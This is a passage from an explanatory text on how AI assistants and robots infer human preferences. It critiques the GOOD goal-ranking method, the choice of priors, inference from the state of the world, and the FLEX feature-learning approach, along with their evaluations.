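One version of the ranking simply asks a language model for the most likely list. The other compares lists in pairs. If the model judges one list more likely, the winner gets two points for wins and the loser two points for losses. If both seem equally likely, each gets one point for a win, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one for a loss. GOOD then describes each list's success rate with a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion. With α equal to the winning points plus one and β equal to the losing points plus one (a different β from the one that measures human reliability),

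mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)]

The assistant treats a list as certain enough to act on if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. A list that wins three comparisons and loses none has α = 7 and β = 1, which gives a mean of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012, so it passes. A list that loses once needs eight wins to pass.

These means are not posterior probabilities. If the model assigns equal probability to all the lists, each one passes after five comparisons, even if they contradict one another, so the assistant would be "certain" both that the shopper wants a lemon cake and that she wants a chocolate one. The variance also shrinks with every comparison, although comparing the same conversation again adds no new evidence from the person. Ma and colleagues make "no claims of optimality or convergence" for the method.

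GOOD always keeps one list called "Baseline", which stands for any goal that the other lists leave out. It serves as a "none of these" hypothesis, but the designer doesn't have to specify how a person with some other goal would behave. The language model judges whether the other lists fit badly enough to prefer "Baseline", and if they do, the assistant can ask another question. This protects the person only if the model recognises a bad fit.

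Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. They compared it with assistants that used the whole conversation, or a summary of it, without tracking goals. In all three areas, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat these assistants at the task, though it used somewhat more computation. The differences were larger for the robot and programming than for groceries, where many baskets could suit the same shopper.

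Language models played the users, following written profiles, and other language models scored most of the results. The researchers checked some of these scores against human ratings:

| Assistant | Groceries: human score | Groceries: model score | Robot: human score | Robot: model score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| whole conversation, no goal tracking | 65% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| GOOD, pairwise ranking | 75% | 82% | 63% | 76% |
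| GOOD, simple ranking | 77% | 84% | 62% | 48% |

People preferred both versions of GOOD, which is better evidence than the model scores alone. But the human and model judges disagreed about how much better the pairwise version was on the robot task. Ma and colleagues report correlations between the judges of 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot. Both correlations are based on three methods, and with so few, unrelated scores would give a correlation of at least 0.85 about 18 per cent of the time.

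The written profiles also limit what the tests can show. Even the unusual ones, such as a person who chooses dinner by tarot reading, already describe the person's wishes in sentences that a language model can follow, and a language model acts them out. GOOD assumes that a real person's wishes also take this form, or that conversation can bring them into it.

### Where the prior probabilities can come from

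A larger set makes the choice of prior more important. Designers can fit the prior to data on many users, as Hadfield-Menell suggests, instead of choosing it by intuition, and this can reduce how much a new user has to teach the robot. In the example of the two paths around the laptop, one detour made a robot that started with even odds 77 per cent confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. If 80 per cent of earlier users had wanted this, and the robot started from that figure, one detour would raise its confidence to 93 per cent.

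The same prior makes the robot slower to learn what an unusual person wants. If she takes the direct path once, the robot still assigns a 39 per cent probability to her wanting to protect the laptop, compared with 14 per cent if it had started from even odds. If none of 10,000 earlier users had a certain preference, a prior equal to the observed frequency gives it a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. Adding one imaginary user with that preference avoids the problem, but this only works for preferences the designer has listed. The robot also has to infer what earlier users wanted, so an error in its model of human behaviour carries over into the prior.

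The robot can also learn from the *state of the world* when it arrives, as Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019. For each candidate reward, it calculates how likely a person with that reward would have been to bring about that state:

P(θ | state) ∝ P(state | θ) × P(θ)

Suppose the robot finds ten cups on a table, none of them in the third of the table nearest the laptop. If the owner doesn't care where the cups stand and places each one at random, this arrangement has probability (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 per cent. If she always keeps cups away from the laptop, this arrangement is certain. Starting from even odds between these two explanations, the robot becomes 98 per cent confident that she wants to protect the laptop.

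She may instead keep her cups at the end away from the laptop because her chair is there. If no candidate reward includes the chair as a feature, the robot wrongly infers that she is concerned about the laptop, when she actually likes having her cups nearby. When a feature is missing, the robot can therefore misread the state of the world in the same way it can misread behaviour.

A language model can supply candidates as well as probabilities. FLEX uses what the model has learned about widely shared preferences to decide which features a correction implies, and GOOD uses it to suggest goals that the person hasn't mentioned. Neither system extracts a complete prior from the model. FLEX assigns equal prior probability to all feature weights and, in theory, to all feature sets. In practice, the language model picks a single new set of features, so its training determines which sets the robot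 considers.

### What a language model leaves out

A language model would probably have helped with many of the omissions described so far. People have written at length about lava, hot drinks near laptops and regret over time spent online, so a model trained on their writing could suggest these features to a designer who had forgotten them. It is less likely to suggest a preference that few people share or that nobody has put into words.

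Ma and colleagues tested choosing among candidate goals separately from generating them. They took 30 multiple-choice questions and represented each of the five possible answers by four differently worded goals. Pairwise ranking chose the correct answer from these 20 goals every time. When a language model instead generated ten goals from the question, the result was correct only 33 per cent of the time. Simpler ranking methods scored between 27 and 34 per cent, and a model that answered directly scored 37 per cent. When the correct answer was missing from the generated goals, no ranking method could have chosen it. The questions weren't about anyone's preferences, so these figures don't measure how often GOOD misses what a user wants.

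A growing set, unlike a fixed one, lets the person correct the language model's omissions, as long as she notices them, can express them and gets the chance before the assistant does something irreversible. If the assistant overlooks the shopper's dairy allergy, she can mention it and the next list of goals can include it. If the set were fixed and made no reference to dairy, nothing she said could add it.

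A person's explanation helps only if the language model uses it. FLEX first asks the model whether the existing features cover a correction, and adds no feature if the model answers yes. Suppose the robot has a feature for distance from the table, and someone tells it to keep the cup low because a high cup blocks her view of her child. The model may answer that the table feature is sufficient. The robot will then keep the cup low even where this blocks her view, for instance when the child is playing on the floor.

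GOOD instructs the model to remove goals that seem unreasonable, which may include a strange goal that the user sincerely holds. The model can propose the goal again later, but may remove it again for the same reason. If the conversation becomes too long for the model to process, GOOD clears its list of goals.

Engineers who use the same language model to list features may also all omit the same one. If they wrote their lists separately, they would probably forget different features, and one robot's failure could alert the designers of another. Tests with simulated users that run on similar models would be unlikely to reveal the shared omission, much as the members of an ensemble make the same error when it comes from their shared training data.

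The experiments described here can't measure how often this happens, because the researchers always decided what the person was supposed to want. They told participants which feature to teach, gave players a blueprint, or wrote a profile for a simulated shopper. A more informative test would let people bring their own wishes, record those wishes before the assistant proposed anything, and count how many ever appeared among its candidates.
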